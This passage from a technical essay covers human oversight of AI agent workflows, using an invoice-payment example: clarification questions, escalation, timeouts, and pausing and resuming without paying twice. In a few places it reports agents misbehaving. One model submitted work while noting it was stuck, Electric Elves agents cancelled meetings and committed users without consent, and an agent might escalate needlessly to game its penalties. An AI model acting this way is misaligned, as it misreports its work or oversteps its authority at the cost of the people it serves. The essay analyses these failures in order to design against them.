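| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The GPT models asked too few questions. Gemini found more of the gaps, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. The benchmark is harsher than most office work, because every task had several gaps and an agent needed all the answers to succeed. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for relevant questions and small penalties for irrelevant ones. It asked better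 questions and solved more tasks, including in the field it hadn't trained on.

When an agent asks for help also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, left out part of the instructions and supplied it at a fixed point in the run. On a set of short tasks with a missing goal, agents succeeded in 40% of cases if they never got the information, 78% if they got it a tenth of the way through, and 50% if three-tenths of the way through. By seven-tenths, the information no longer helped. When input data was missing instead, the value of supplying it fell more slowly.

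According to the paper's summary, answers after the midpoint are worse than none, but the paper's results don't support this in general. On software repairs, supplying the goal nine-tenths of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. A late answer often helps while the agent can still change its work, but it can't help with the €48,000 if the bank has already sent the money.

The researchers also let three models decide whether to ask questions, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, around the midpoint, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task lacked some information, so asking in about half of them is hardly excessive, though Gulati and colleagues say GPT-5.2 asked too often. Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%). They suggest that better questions might explain the difference,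 but this fits poorly with their observation that GPT-5.2's questions were more specific.

A workflow should settle the goal before work begins and allow further questions after each step that brings in new information. Requiring every question at the start wouldn't solve the problem. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude only the task description, without access to the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. In the invoice workflow, the intake agent can ask at the start which company in the group is paying, but nobody can ask about the changed account until an agent has compared it with the supplier's file.

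Data from real use are more encouraging, though they answer a narrower question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. Its reasons for stopping included:

- offering a choice between approaches (35%);
- gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%);
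- clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%);
- requesting missing credentials or access (12%);
- getting approval before an action (11%).

Experienced users approved everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked first.

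Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself classified its reasons for stopping, and nearly all the sessions involved software. The figures also don't measure how often the agent should have asked and didn't, which is the failure that matters most for a payment.

### What should the message contain?

A good question is narrow. In an example from Oracle A-Team, a workflow finds two active suppliers with the same name and asks which of two supplier numbers the user means, instead of reporting that it couldn't process the request. The blog recommends that a handoff explain what happened, what the workflow already tried and what has to happen next. A person who has to make a decision also needs the options and a deadline. For the €48,000 invoice, the message could look like this:

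```
TO           Finance manager
DECISION     Can you phone the supplier to confirm its new account?
WHY YOU      Policy forbids payment until the supplier confirms by
             phone, and only you can lift the stop

OPTIONS      1  Call, then release or reject the payment
             2  Name a colleague to make the call
             3  Reject the new account without calling

EVIDENCE     Invoice for €48,000; amount matches the purchase order
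             New account ends in 7730; account on file ends in 2214
             The change arrived by email (attached)
NOT KNOWN    Who holds the new account
TRIED        Asked the bank for the holder's name twice; no answer
DONE SO FAR  No money sent; supplier not notified

CALL         The number in the signed contract, not the one in the email
REPLY BY     Thursday, 15:00; the invoice is due on Friday
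MEANWHILE    All payments to the new account stay frozen
THEN         The workflow resumes at the account check
```

The message leaves out "pay now" as an option because the policy forbids it. It states that no money has left, so the finance manager knows whether she is preventing a loss or responding to one. An ordinary program should copy the account numbers, the policy and the telephone number from the company's files. If an agent wrote those lines, a forged email could lead it to include the forger's number.

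### How escalation fails

An escalation ladder can end with nobody. Suppose the payment agent escalates to the orchestrator, the orchestrator to the finance manager, and the finance manager to a head of finance who left in March. Each step is valid, but the decision ends up in a mailbox that nobody reads. The last position needs a named person and a deputy, both with the authority to decide. A company can find dead ends by sending a harmless test case up every route, and repeating the test whenever somebody leaves. (When silence should move a decision up the ladder is a matter for the timeout rule.)

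Agents can also pass work back and forth. Tomašev and colleagues describe a task that moves repeatedly between agents that are only marginally qualified for it. For example, one intake agent reads Portuguese badly and another reads tables badly, so each returns a Portuguese invoice with a large table to the other. The researchers propose three remedies for markets in which agents bid for work:

- a cooling-off period before an agent can bid for the same task again;
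- smaller changes to an agent's reputation after each result, so that one failure doesn't immediately send the work elsewhere;
- fees that rise each time the task changes hands.

They haven't tested these remedies. Inside one company, a transfer count on the record may be enough. Each new agent must have a skill, tool or document that the previous one lacked, and after two transfers the invoice goes to a person. If no better agent existed, a cooling-off period alone would only slow the exchange.

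Sending every escalation to the finance manager would overload her, because the triggers add up. If six triggers each flag 5% of invoices independently, about 26% of invoices set off at least one. With 400 invoices a week, that is 106 escalations, or nearly nine hours of work at five minutes each, and her attention will fall long before the end. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with a manager's "span of control", the number of people one manager can supervise effectively. Most of these decisions don't need her. Purchasing can explain an amount that doesn't match an order, and an IT administrator can replace an expired password. Counting escalations by trigger also helps, since a high rate may come from a poor invoice form that the company could fix.

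Finally, an agent or a person can escalate to avoid responsibility. If a company penalizes an agent for wrong payments but never for needless escalations, the agent scores best by escalating everything. A small penalty for irrelevant questions, like the one Trinh and colleagues used in training, addresses this, although too large a penalty would teach the agent to stay silent. A workflow can also require each escalation to name the missing fact, skill or authority, and reject it if the record already contains the answer. People need a similar rule. A manager who forwards the €48,000 decision with "please advise" should remain responsible for it until the recipient accepts it, because otherwise each can later claim the other was handling it.

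## How long should a workflow wait, and what should it do when no answer comes?

A good question to the right person can still go unanswered because she is travelling, asleep or in a meeting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a case where this went badly. Their system, Electric Elves, served a research group at the University of Southern California in 2000. Each member had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. Friday learned from its user's earlier choices when to decide alone and when to ask.

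At first, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues waited in the meeting room, not knowing whether the user was coming. The developers then set a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. This helped, but once the system ran around the clock, one Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a timeout, another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, and a third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

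Friday's five-minute limit suited only some questions. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. If an answer is equally likely to come in each minute of waiting, users would answer about 63% of workstation questions within the limit, 8% of handheld questions and 0.2% of presentation questions, so Friday would decide nearly all the presentation questions alone.

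### Planning for silence

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with transfer-of-control strategies. Each strategy is a planned sequence that sets who may decide, for how long, and what the agent does to gain time. In their notation, H(5)A gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide. The action D changes arrangements with other people so that a late decision does less harm, for example by moving a meeting back 15 minutes, but it also disrupts their schedules. An agent following H(5)DH(10)A would ask the human, wait five minutes, postpone the meeting, wait another ten minutes, and then decide if it still had no answer.

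The expected utility of asking a person for up to T minutes and then acting is:

```
EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt  +  S(T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

p(t)   probability density of an answer at time t
S(T)   probability that no answer has come by time T
Q_H    expected quality of the person's decision
Q_A    expected quality of the agent's decision
W(t)   cost of having waited until time t
```

The first part covers cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers the rest. Quality includes both the chance of a mistake and the damage it would do, so an agent that is usually right can still have a very low Q_A if its rare mistakes do serious damage.

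Scerri and colleagues used estimates for their own users to calculate the value of several strategies for a small meeting whose participant was away from the department. Acting at once was worth 14.8, asking and then acting 31.4, and asking, postponing and then acting 28.0. Waiting without a limit was worth about minus 60 million. The last figure is extreme because they assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking is more informative than the numbers. For a large meeting where the absent user had only a passive role, asking first was worth no more than acting at once.

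In the new version, a program calculated the best action for each of 2,800 possible situations per meeting, including where the user was and how often the meeting had already moved. The program penalized repeated postponements more heavily and ruled out a fourth postponement. Users could add their own prohibitions, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime. None of the earlier serious failures recurred, and the remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. These results from months of real use are encouraging, but all ten users belonged to the developers' own research group.

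A workflow doesn't always need such elaborate planning. The costs and response times for choosing a presenter hardly varied from week to week, so the developers replaced the calculation with three lines of code that asked a person and then decided.

### When to stop waiting

The formula gives a simple stopping rule if the quality of both decisions is constant and an answer is equally likely in every minute. (The derivation and the numbers below are original arithmetic, not results from Scerri and colleagues.)

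Suppose the workflow has already waited T minutes and could wait a moment longer. Let λ be the response rate, the chance per minute that an answer arrives. An answer would improve the decision by Q_H − Q_A, so the expected benefit of another minute is λ × (Q_H − Q_A). The cost of that minute is W′(T), the rate at which the waiting cost is rising. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit is greater, so the best limit is where the two are equal:

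```
λ × (Q_H − Q_A) = W′(T)
```

Suppose the person's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4, the person takes 20 minutes to answer on average, and waiting t minutes reduces the value of either decision by 0.005t². Then λ is 1/20, or 0.05, and after T minutes the loss from waiting grows at 0.01T per minute.

```
0.05 × (10 − 4) = 0.01 × T
            0.3 = 0.01 × T
              T = 30 minutes

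EU = 4 + ∫₀³⁰ e^(−0.05t) × (0.3 − 0.01t) dt
   = 4 + 4.66 − 1.77
   = 6.89
```

Now suppose the agent's decision is worth −20 instead of 4, because it might cancel an important meeting. The gap in quality grows from 6 to 30, and the best time limit rises from 30 minutes to 150.

| Strategy | Agent's decision worth 4 | Agent's decision worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4.0 | −20.0 |
| Wait up to 5 minutes | 5.2 | −13.5 |
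| Wait up to 30 minutes | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Wait up to 150 minutes | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Wait without limit | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A five-minute limit is a little too short in the first case and disastrous in the second, which is roughly the case the research meeting was in. With the dangerous fallback, even the best limit is hardly better than no limit, because the person will almost certainly have answered within 150 minutes. Finding a safer fallback therefore helps more here than adjusting the limit.

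Under this rule, an unlimited wait sometimes makes sense. If the harm from waiting grows by a steady 0.2 per minute, the benefit of another minute is always 0.3, so the workflow should never stop waiting. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for harm that doesn't accelerate. But this holds only if the person is as likely to answer after three days of silence as after three minutes, which is seldom true.

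Suppose there is a 20% chance that she is away and won't answer. Each minute without a reply makes this more likely, so the expected benefit of waiting falls. In the first example, the best limit drops from 30 minutes to about 18, by which time the chance that she is away has risen to 39%.

The same numbers help explain the 50 delays. Suppose nobody has answered after 30 minutes, and postponing would reset the penalty for waiting to its starting level. The agent can then expect 6.9 from starting the wait again, compared with 4 from acting now, so postponing is worth up to 2.9. The calculation is the same after another 30 minutes without an answer, so an agent that assigns the same small penalty to every postponement will keep postponing. It needs a penalty that rises with each postponement, a limit on postponements, or the ability to infer from a long silence that the person is away.

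### Five default actions

A default action has to work without knowing what the reviewer would have answered, so a designer should compare its cost in both cases.

| Default after a timeout | If she would have approved | If she would have refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A good action is lost, and somebody has to request it again | No harm |
| Proceed | No harm beyond the wait | The full damage of the action |
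| Hold | The delay continues | The question stays open and occupies somebody's list |
| Ask someone else | Some delay and another interruption | Depends on the second person's judgement |
| Take a reversible partial step | Less delay | The cost of undoing the step |

If no answer comes, a workflow can proceed with an action that is easy to correct, such as filing an invoice under a provisional cost category. It can refuse a request that no longer serves a purpose after the deadline, such as permission to use a discount that expires at noon. The policy forbids paying the €48,000 invoice until the supplier has confirmed the account, so the workflow can't pay it just because no one has replied.

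Paying by default when the finance manager doesn't answer can raise the fraud rate, because a forger who learns of the default can send a false invoice during her holiday. At the earlier fraud rate of one in 200, paying without verification has an expected loss of €240, less than the €960 discount the company could lose by holding the money past Friday, but a higher fraud rate would increase that loss. If the company still considers the discount worth the risk, it should change the policy openly instead of letting a timeout change it.

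Holding keeps the money safe, but a hold without another deadline can last indefinitely. It should have a date on which the workflow asks again or asks somebody else. Other work can continue during the hold. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which an agent whose action needs approval gets a reference number and an estimated waiting time, and can then do other tasks until a message brings the decision. The payment agent could process the week's undisputed invoices, as long as the freeze on the new account stays in force.

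Asking someone else works best if the first person can still answer. When the time limit passes, the workflow can send the question to a deputy while still letting the finance manager answer it. If each is independently away one-fifth of the time, both are away 4% of the time. That figure will be much higher between Christmas and New Year, when people tend to take leave at the same time.

A partial step for the invoice would be to enter the transfer in the bank's system without releasing it. Once the finance manager confirms the account, she can release the money in a few seconds. Asking the supplier to keep the discount open until Monday would be a D action, because it makes the delay less expensive without deciding anything.

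A workflow also needs a default for when an agent fails to vote. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes a coordinator that marks a failed agent as non-participating and continues if enough others remain. This would weaken the safeguard on a payment that needs all three approvals. In the earlier example of three independent agents, relying on the remaining two would raise the share of forged invoices paid from 0.8% to 4%. The missing vote should therefore count as a refusal, or another agent should replace the silent one.

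### Limits in current tools

Developers mostly have to decide for themselves how long a workflow waits and what it does if no answer comes. LangGraph's interrupt waits indefinitely by default, and OpenAI describes an approval in its agent software as a pause that lasts until a person approves or rejects the action. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who run agents on its servers, recommends a time limit to prevent indefinite waits. Cloudflare's approval function can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running, and the guide's expense-claim example sets a seven-day limit.

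After those seven days, the function returns no approval, and the developer's code determines what happens next. Cloudflare suggests escalating or rejecting automatically. The example reports an error with the words "escalating to manager" and ends the run, but it contains no code to contact a manager. If a developer copied it unchanged, a timeout would stop the expense claim and someone would have to discover the error.

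Another of Cloudflare's examples schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation after 24, and checks each time whether the request is still open. These are clock hours, so if an agent sends a request at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the reminder is due at 9 p.m. and the escalation at 5 p.m. on Saturday, before the reviewer has had a working hour to respond. A company with office hours should count working time instead, except when waiting overnight would increase the harm.

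The limit also has to leave time for the steps that follow it, so a designer should start from the last moment the decision is still useful and subtract the time each later step needs. A seven-day limit is useless for an invoice due on Friday. If the deputy usually needs half a day and the phone call another hour, the finance manager's exclusive time has to end by Thursday morning at the latest.

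### Slow or dead?

A timeout on an agent also can't distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one. If the checking agent hasn't replied after two minutes, it may have crashed, it may still be reading a long contract, or its reply may be delayed. The orchestrator can be sure of a crash only if the wait has exceeded a known limit on how long a healthy agent and its messages can take.

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) studied what computers can still achieve without such a bound. A failure detector is a component that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed, and its list may be wrong. Chandra and Toueg judge detectors by their completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that a detector eventually suspects every process that has crashed, and accuracy limits how often it suspects healthy ones. A detector could satisfy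 either property alone by suspecting every process or none, but it would not distinguish crashed processes from healthy ones.

In the simplest implementation, every process regularly sends an "I am alive" message, often called a heartbeat. If the message is late, the receiver suspects that the sender has failed. If the message then arrives, the receiver withdraws the suspicion and allows that sender more time in future. In many practical systems, the time limits eventually become long enough that false suspicions stop, at least for some healthy processes.

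Chandra and Toueg's algorithms also tolerate a detector that keeps making mistakes. The processes may then fail to reach a decision, but they never reach contradictory decisions. Workflows should have the same property. If the orchestrator wrongly marks the payment agent as dead, the company may lose time, but it must not pay twice.

Designers of agent systems disagree about where a heartbeat should come from. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for networks of agents that trade with each other, sends it through a separate program next to the agent, because a model's normal thinking time could otherwise exceed a three-second limit and be treated as a crash. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reporting what agents are doing, recommends sending it from the agent's main loop, because a separate process can keep sending heartbeats while the agent's work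 is stuck.

Both concerns are justified, and a progress counter addresses them. In the draft standard, an agent can include a number in each heartbeat that rises after every completed step, such as a model call or a message. The server draws two different conclusions:

- If nothing arrives for 2.5 heartbeat intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable. For an agent that reports every ten seconds, this happens after 25 seconds.
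- If heartbeats arrive but the number hasn't risen for a time set for that agent, it marks the agent as stalled.

A task that is waiting for approval doesn't count as stalled. Otherwise, the payment agent would look broken whenever the finance manager was slow to answer, and restarting it could lose the approval request. The counter doesn't show whether the steps are useful, so an agent stuck in a loop would still appear to be making progress.

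Time limits also have to allow for slow starts and long data transfers. *T1* (2026) describes a system for training agents in which each training step took about an hour. Its developers saw it fail by waiting indefinitely rather than crashing, with one unresponsive participant holding up all the others. They gave each new participant 600 seconds before regular checks began, then checked every 30 seconds with a deadline of 120 seconds. They set deadlines for control commands but not for large data transfers, which can take several minutes even when nothing is wrong.

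*AGNT2* advises callers to base the limit on the time within which an agent completes 99% of its requests. This still produces false alarms, because if 400 invoices a week each need four model calls, 16 of the 1,600 calls will exceed the limit even when nothing is wrong. The late answers may also be more valuable than those that arrive on time. *Late but Valuable* (2026) compared answers with and without extended reasoning at a limit of 2.1 seconds. In one run, answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning had a measured gain of 0.526, compared with 0.049 for answers with none, but none of the long ones arrived on time. The model may have reasoned longer in cases where there was more to gain, so the difference doesn't show how much the reasoning itself contributed.

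An out-of-office reply or a calendar entry can show that a person is unavailable, much as a missed heartbeat does for an agent. If the finance manager's calendar shows a ten-hour flight, the workflow should send the request to her deputy without waiting for a timeout.

### Actions that finish after the timeout

A timeout ends the caller's wait, but it doesn't necessarily stop the action. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested this using small programs with no language model, in which a deadline passed while a tool was still working. Khan calls an action a "timeout zombie" if it takes effect after the software has reported a timeout.

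| Software | What happened after the deadline |
|---|---|
| LangGraph, Python version | The action still took effect |
| LangGraph, JavaScript version | The action still took effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The action still took effect |
| Temporal | The action still took effect, as its documentation warns |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | The action did not take effect after the timeout |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Interruptible tools stopped; the software refused to put a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt |
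| CrewAI | The caller had to wait until the action had taken effect, and then received a timeout error |

Microsoft's framework and the Python version of LangGraph had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from outside. The tests show what each program can do but don't measure how often it happens in practice. OpenAI's refusal is inconvenient for developers but keeps them from relying on a limit that doesn't work. CrewAI's behaviour is particularly bad for retries because the error arrives after the action has succeeded.

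Suppose the payment agent tells the bank to send €48,000 and gets no answer within 30 seconds. The instruction may never have arrived, the bank may still be working on it, or the bank may have sent the money without the confirmation reaching the agent. If the agent treats the timeout as a failure and tries again, the company may pay the €48,000 twice.

The payment tool should therefore record the result as "unknown" and ask the bank whether it has a payment with that reference. If the bank finds one, the tool records it and doesn't try again. If the bank finds none, the first instruction may still be on its way, so the tool can retry safely only if it uses the same reference and the bank recognises duplicates, which makes the instruction idempotent. If the bank can't answer or doesn't recognise duplicates, a person has to decide.

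In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) generate the reference from the approval record, so every retry of an approved action has the same reference. They acknowledge that this prevents duplicates only if the external system honours the reference.

The workflow must also prevent a replaced agent from resuming its old task. *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, uses leases, which are permissions that expire. If an agent fails mid-task, another can take over only with a new lease, issued after a check of the current state. If the first agent later sends a command under its old lease, the system rejects it. The payment tool could likewise reject commands from an agent whose invoice the orchestrator has given to another. But this wouldn't cancel an instruction that had already reached the bank.

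### Late answers and expired approvals

Suppose the finance manager's time runs out at three on Thursday, the question goes to her deputy, and she answers at four. Her answer could conflict with the deputy's, or it could refer to a situation that no longer exists. The workflow needs a rule for each case:

| State of the decision | A late approval | A late refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Still open | Counts if the request is unchanged and still valid | Counts |
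| Deputy refused | Goes into the record but doesn't restart the payment | Confirms the refusal |
| Deputy approved, money not yet sent | Confirms the approval | Stops the payment until the two have spoken |
| Money sent | Goes into the record | Starts an attempt to recover the money |

The table's rules are more lenient for refusals because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a wrong payment. They also require the workflow to record each decision in a single uninterruptible step, like a version check on a shared file. Otherwise, two approvals arriving in the same second could each start a payment.

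An approval can also arrive on time but expire before anybody uses it. A fingerprint of the approved values already catches a changed account number. Bindschaedler and colleagues also tie the approval to the version of the company's policy and the route the work took to reach approval, and a separate program blocks the action if either doesn't match. Only that program holds the password for the external system, so an agent can't go around it.

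Their design is stricter when a workflow reuses an earlier decision. The policy must be the same version, the relevant facts must match exactly, and the earlier reviewer must still have the necessary authority. A deputy's approval from her last week in the job would fail this test a month later. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried the design on 271,035 records of past decisions, mostly to see whether it could reconstruct them. They didn't test it in a working approval system, so there is no evidence yet of how many outdated approvals it would stop or how many extra reviews it would cause.

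An agent's model, instructions or tools may change during a long wait, so OpenAI advises developers to store a version marker with the saved run. The facts may also change, which the saved request can't show.

The payment tool therefore needs an expiry time for each approval, and it needs to check the supplier's file again before it pays. The expiry time should depend on how quickly the facts can change. Confirmation of a bank account might reasonably last until the next working day, but approval of an exchange rate may be out of date within minutes.

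## How can a workflow be paused and resumed without damage?

A workflow that waits for the finance manager's answer stops at a point its designer chose, but a pause can also come at any other moment. Suppose she hears that forged emails about bank details are going round and wants all payments stopped while somebody investigates. By then, the payment agent may have sent an instruction to the bank, the intake agent may be halfway through changing a supplier's file, and a lookup agent may be waiting for an answer from another company.

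### Pausing a step, pausing a workflow and ending it

Durable workflow engines have the most precise rules for such cases. They record a workflow's progress as it runs, so that it can continue after a crash or a wait of several days. Two guides to one of these engines, Temporal's *Workflow Pause* and Temporal's *Activity Operations*, describe four controls:

| Control | What stops | What can carry on |
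|---|---|---|
| Pause a step | New attempts at that step | An attempt already running; the rest of the workflow |
| Pause the workflow | New steps in that run | Attempts already running, sub-workflows and timers |
| Cancel | The workflow, once its code has cleaned up | The clean-up |
| Terminate | The workflow, at once and without a clean-up | Anything an outside system has already accepted |

A pause suits a problem that somebody expects to fix. In an example from Temporal, a loan application goes through six steps, and if one fails permanently, the workflow suspends itself until an operator sends a correction. Termination suits work that should never continue, such as paying an invoice that turned out to be forged. Cancelling is gentler because it lets the workflow clean up before it stops. However, a paused Temporal workflow only records a cancellation request, so a manager who pauses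 and then cancels must lift the pause before the workflow can clean up.

"Pause" can also mean different things in different engines. In Hatchet's *Pausing Workflows*, a pause keeps new runs from starting but lets current runs continue, so a €48,000 payment already in progress could still go out. Temporal's pause holds one run and leaves all others alone, so an operator who paused that payment's run would not stop runs for other invoices from paying the same account. The finance manager wants to stop payments, so the payment tool has to enforce the stop whichever engine the company uses.

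### A pause in order

The orchestrator first stops new actions by setting a flag that the payment tool reads before every transfer. If it tried to settle earlier actions first, the agents would keep adding new ones.

It then has to account for actions that have already started. When an operator pauses a workflow, Temporal lets running attempts finish and doesn't show when the last one has ended. A pause on a single step can interrupt a running attempt, but Temporal delivers the request through the step's heartbeat, so an attempt that sends no heartbeats keeps running. Temporal warns that a successful response means only that it accepted the request. So an operator who sees "paused" at 10:03 can't be sure that no money will leave at 10:04. The orchestrator needs its own list of started actions, and the workflow is fully paused only when each is marked "done", "not done" or "unknown". If a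 transfer is marked "unknown", the orchestrator should check with the bank, as it would after a timeout.

Some actions are safe only if they are completed together. Suppose the intake agent enters a new account number in the supplier's file and then adds a warning that nobody has confirmed it. If the workflow pauses between these two steps, any other workflow can read the number without the warning. The designer should make the workflow save both changes at once, or make the pause wait until both are complete.

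The stop also has to reach the sub-agents. Temporal's pause doesn't extend to child workflows, which are those started by the main workflow. But when the main workflow closes, the engine terminates them by default, as Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* explains. A company that has tested only termination might assume that a pause stops them too. The stop should start at the top of the chain and move down, because an agent that is still running may treat a stopped sub-agent as a failure and start a replacement.

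Suppose the payment agent has three sub-agents, each of them has three more, and each of the 12 stop messages independently has a 98% chance of working. The chance that all 12 work is only 78%. Each agent should therefore confirm that it has stopped, and the orchestrator should treat any agent that hasn't confirmed as still running. If every agent must also renew a lease with the orchestrator each minute, an agent that never receives its stop message can't start anything new once its lease runs out.

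Only now should the orchestrator save the final checkpoint, because an earlier one would miss results that arrived in the meantime. It should contain:

- the record, with its open conditions and unanswered questions;
- the list of started actions and their marks;
- the version numbers of the files the agents had read;
- the tasks that sub-agents still have open.

The checkpoint must be stored where it will survive a restart, and the workflow must be able to find it again. LangChain explains that in LangGraph, a new identifier starts a new run with an empty state. A program that used a new identifier by mistake would therefore continue work on the invoice without its history or its stop condition.

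When a workflow pauses, it needs to keep or release each lock. If an agent reserved the supplier's file but hasn't changed it, the workflow should release the lock so that others can work. If the file is half changed, the workflow should keep the lock until somebody repairs the file. That lock should have a named owner, because the pause may last over a weekend.

Finally, the workflow records who paused it, why, and who may resume it. Temporal's history keeps a record of who paused a workflow and why, but the record of a paused step disappears once the step ends. If the finance manager pauses payments because of the forged emails and an IT administrator pauses them because the bank's system is down, a single on/off switch would let the administrator restart everything when the bank's system is back, despite the finance manager's pause. Each of them should place a separate hold, and payments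 should resume only when both holds are gone.

### How resuming can pay twice

Like LangGraph, Temporal reruns code after an interruption. It rebuilds a workflow after a crash by replaying the code against the recorded history, and reports an error if the code now issues different commands, according to Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*. In both, developers are supposed to keep actions that affect outside systems in separate units, so that the engine can record each result.

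Calls to a language model belong in such units too, because the same model can answer differently the second time. If the intake agent rereads the invoice after the pause, the workflow may continue with a different record from the one the finance manager approved.

Now suppose the supplier has confirmed the new account by phone and she has released the €48,000. A single LangGraph step instructs the bank to pay and then asks her which cost centre to charge. What happens when she answers depends on whether the payment instruction carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request.

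| Time | Without a key | With the key "invoice 2291, payment 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The bank sends €48,000 | The bank sends €48,000 and stores the key with the result |
| 10:03 | The step asks for the cost centre and pauses | The step asks for the cost centre and pauses |
| 14:30 | She answers, and the step instructs the bank again | She answers, and the step instructs the bank again |
| 14:31 | The bank sends another €48,000 | The bank recognises the key and returns the first result |
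| Total | €96,000 | €48,000 |

Moving the question into a later step would also prevent this repeat. In a forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, developers complain that splitting steps feels like "ceremony forced by the runtime". They had found an internal marker that is set when a step resumes, but it is also set after an ordinary retry. Even after splitting, the payment step would need a key, because it can crash after the bank has acted and before the engine has recorded the result, and the engine may then run it again.

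The key has to exist before the first attempt. A step that generates a random key each time it runs would send a new one after the pause, so *Durable Agents with Temporal* recommends that the workflow generate the key and pass it to the tool. AGNT5, a vendor of workflow software, derives the key from the workflow run and the business object, such as a refund ticket. Including the run is risky for a payment because when an operator resets a paused Temporal workflow, the engine ends the current run and starts a new one, which would change any key containing the run's identifier.

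The invoice number stays the same after a reset, but using it alone as the key would also block a legitimate second payment, such as one made after the bank has returned the first. The key in the table therefore ends in a counter, which only the finance manager can increase. The supplier's name and the amount would make a worse key, because each monthly rent payment after the first would be blocked as a duplicate.

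Resuming can also attach an answer to the wrong question. If a LangGraph step contains several interrupts, the software matches answers to questions only by order. Suppose the finance manager says yes to using a discount, then no when asked whether the supplier has confirmed the account. If the discount expires before her second answer, the step skips the discount question when it reruns. The account question is now first, so LangGraph matches it with her "yes". LangChain tells developers not to skip interrupts conditionally, and asking one question per step is the safest way to comply.

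### What changes during a long pause

Pausing a workflow doesn't pause its deadlines. In Temporal, timers keep running and messages queue up during a pause, and the workflow processes them all when it resumes. If the finance manager's time to answer ran out on Wednesday and the pause ends on Friday, the timeout's default action could start before she has seen the question. Reviewers' time limits should therefore exclude the pause, although the invoice's due date stays the same.

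A checkpoint preserves the facts as they were when the workflow saved it. Suppose a payment depends on ten facts, and each independently has a 1% chance of changing on any day. The chance that at least one has changed is about 10% after one day and 76% after two weeks. The workflow should compare saved version numbers with current ones and repeat any check whose sources have changed.

Permissions can also lapse during a pause. The payment agent's authority in the handoff record expires on Friday at 18:00, so a workflow that resumes on Monday needs a new grant. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes agent identity software that evaluates access rules at each call instead of fixing them when it issues a credential. If the company withdraws a permission during a pause, the agent can no longer use it at the next call.

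Approvals need a stricter test than whether the payment details are unchanged. If the finance manager approved a payment on Monday and stopped all payments on Tuesday because of forged emails, she approved it without knowing about the forgeries. Payments to recently changed accounts should go back to her, even if the details still match.

At 400 invoices a week, a pause of three working days leaves about 240 waiting. Releasing them all at once could overload the bank's interface and send her too many questions at the same time. Temporal can stagger a batch of restarted steps to avoid overloading other systems. A sensible approach is to release one payment, confirm the result with the bank, and then release the rest in small groups.

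### Waiting for an agent outside the company

The orchestrator can inspect the company's own agents, but it has less access to an outside agent that verifies bank accounts. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for communication between agents from different makers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the caller can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. It sees only a task and the states the task passes through.

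The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines two waiting states. "Input required" means the agent needs more information, such as the supplier's tax number. "Auth required" means it needs a credential or, as AGNTCY describes it, a person's consent to a risky action. By default, a call returns when the task has ended or entered one of these waiting states. A payment agent that treats every returned call as a finished check would therefore be wrong when the check is still waiting for information or authorization.

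If the verification agent needs consent, the payment agent can mark its own task as waiting for authorization too, and the request can pass up the chain this way until it reaches the finance manager. According to a working draft of the standard quoted by AGNTCY, agents must not treat this waiting state by itself as permission. A credential obtained this way doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. The standard leaves the scope, duration and withdrawal of the permission to the developers, the issuer of the credential or an extension.

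The company has less control when it wants to pause the outside agent. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists 11 operations, including one to cancel a task but none to pause or resume it. Cancellation may fail, for example because the task has already finished. If it succeeds, the task ends and accepts no more messages, so the company has to start a new one after the pause. Pausing the workflow can therefore leave the outside agent working, so the orchestrator should hold any answer that arrives during the pause until the workflow resumes.

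Sending a "please stop" message is an unreliable alternative, because the specification rules out relying on messages to deliver critical information, and the agent might not act on the message even if it arrives.

### Stops that an agent can only read

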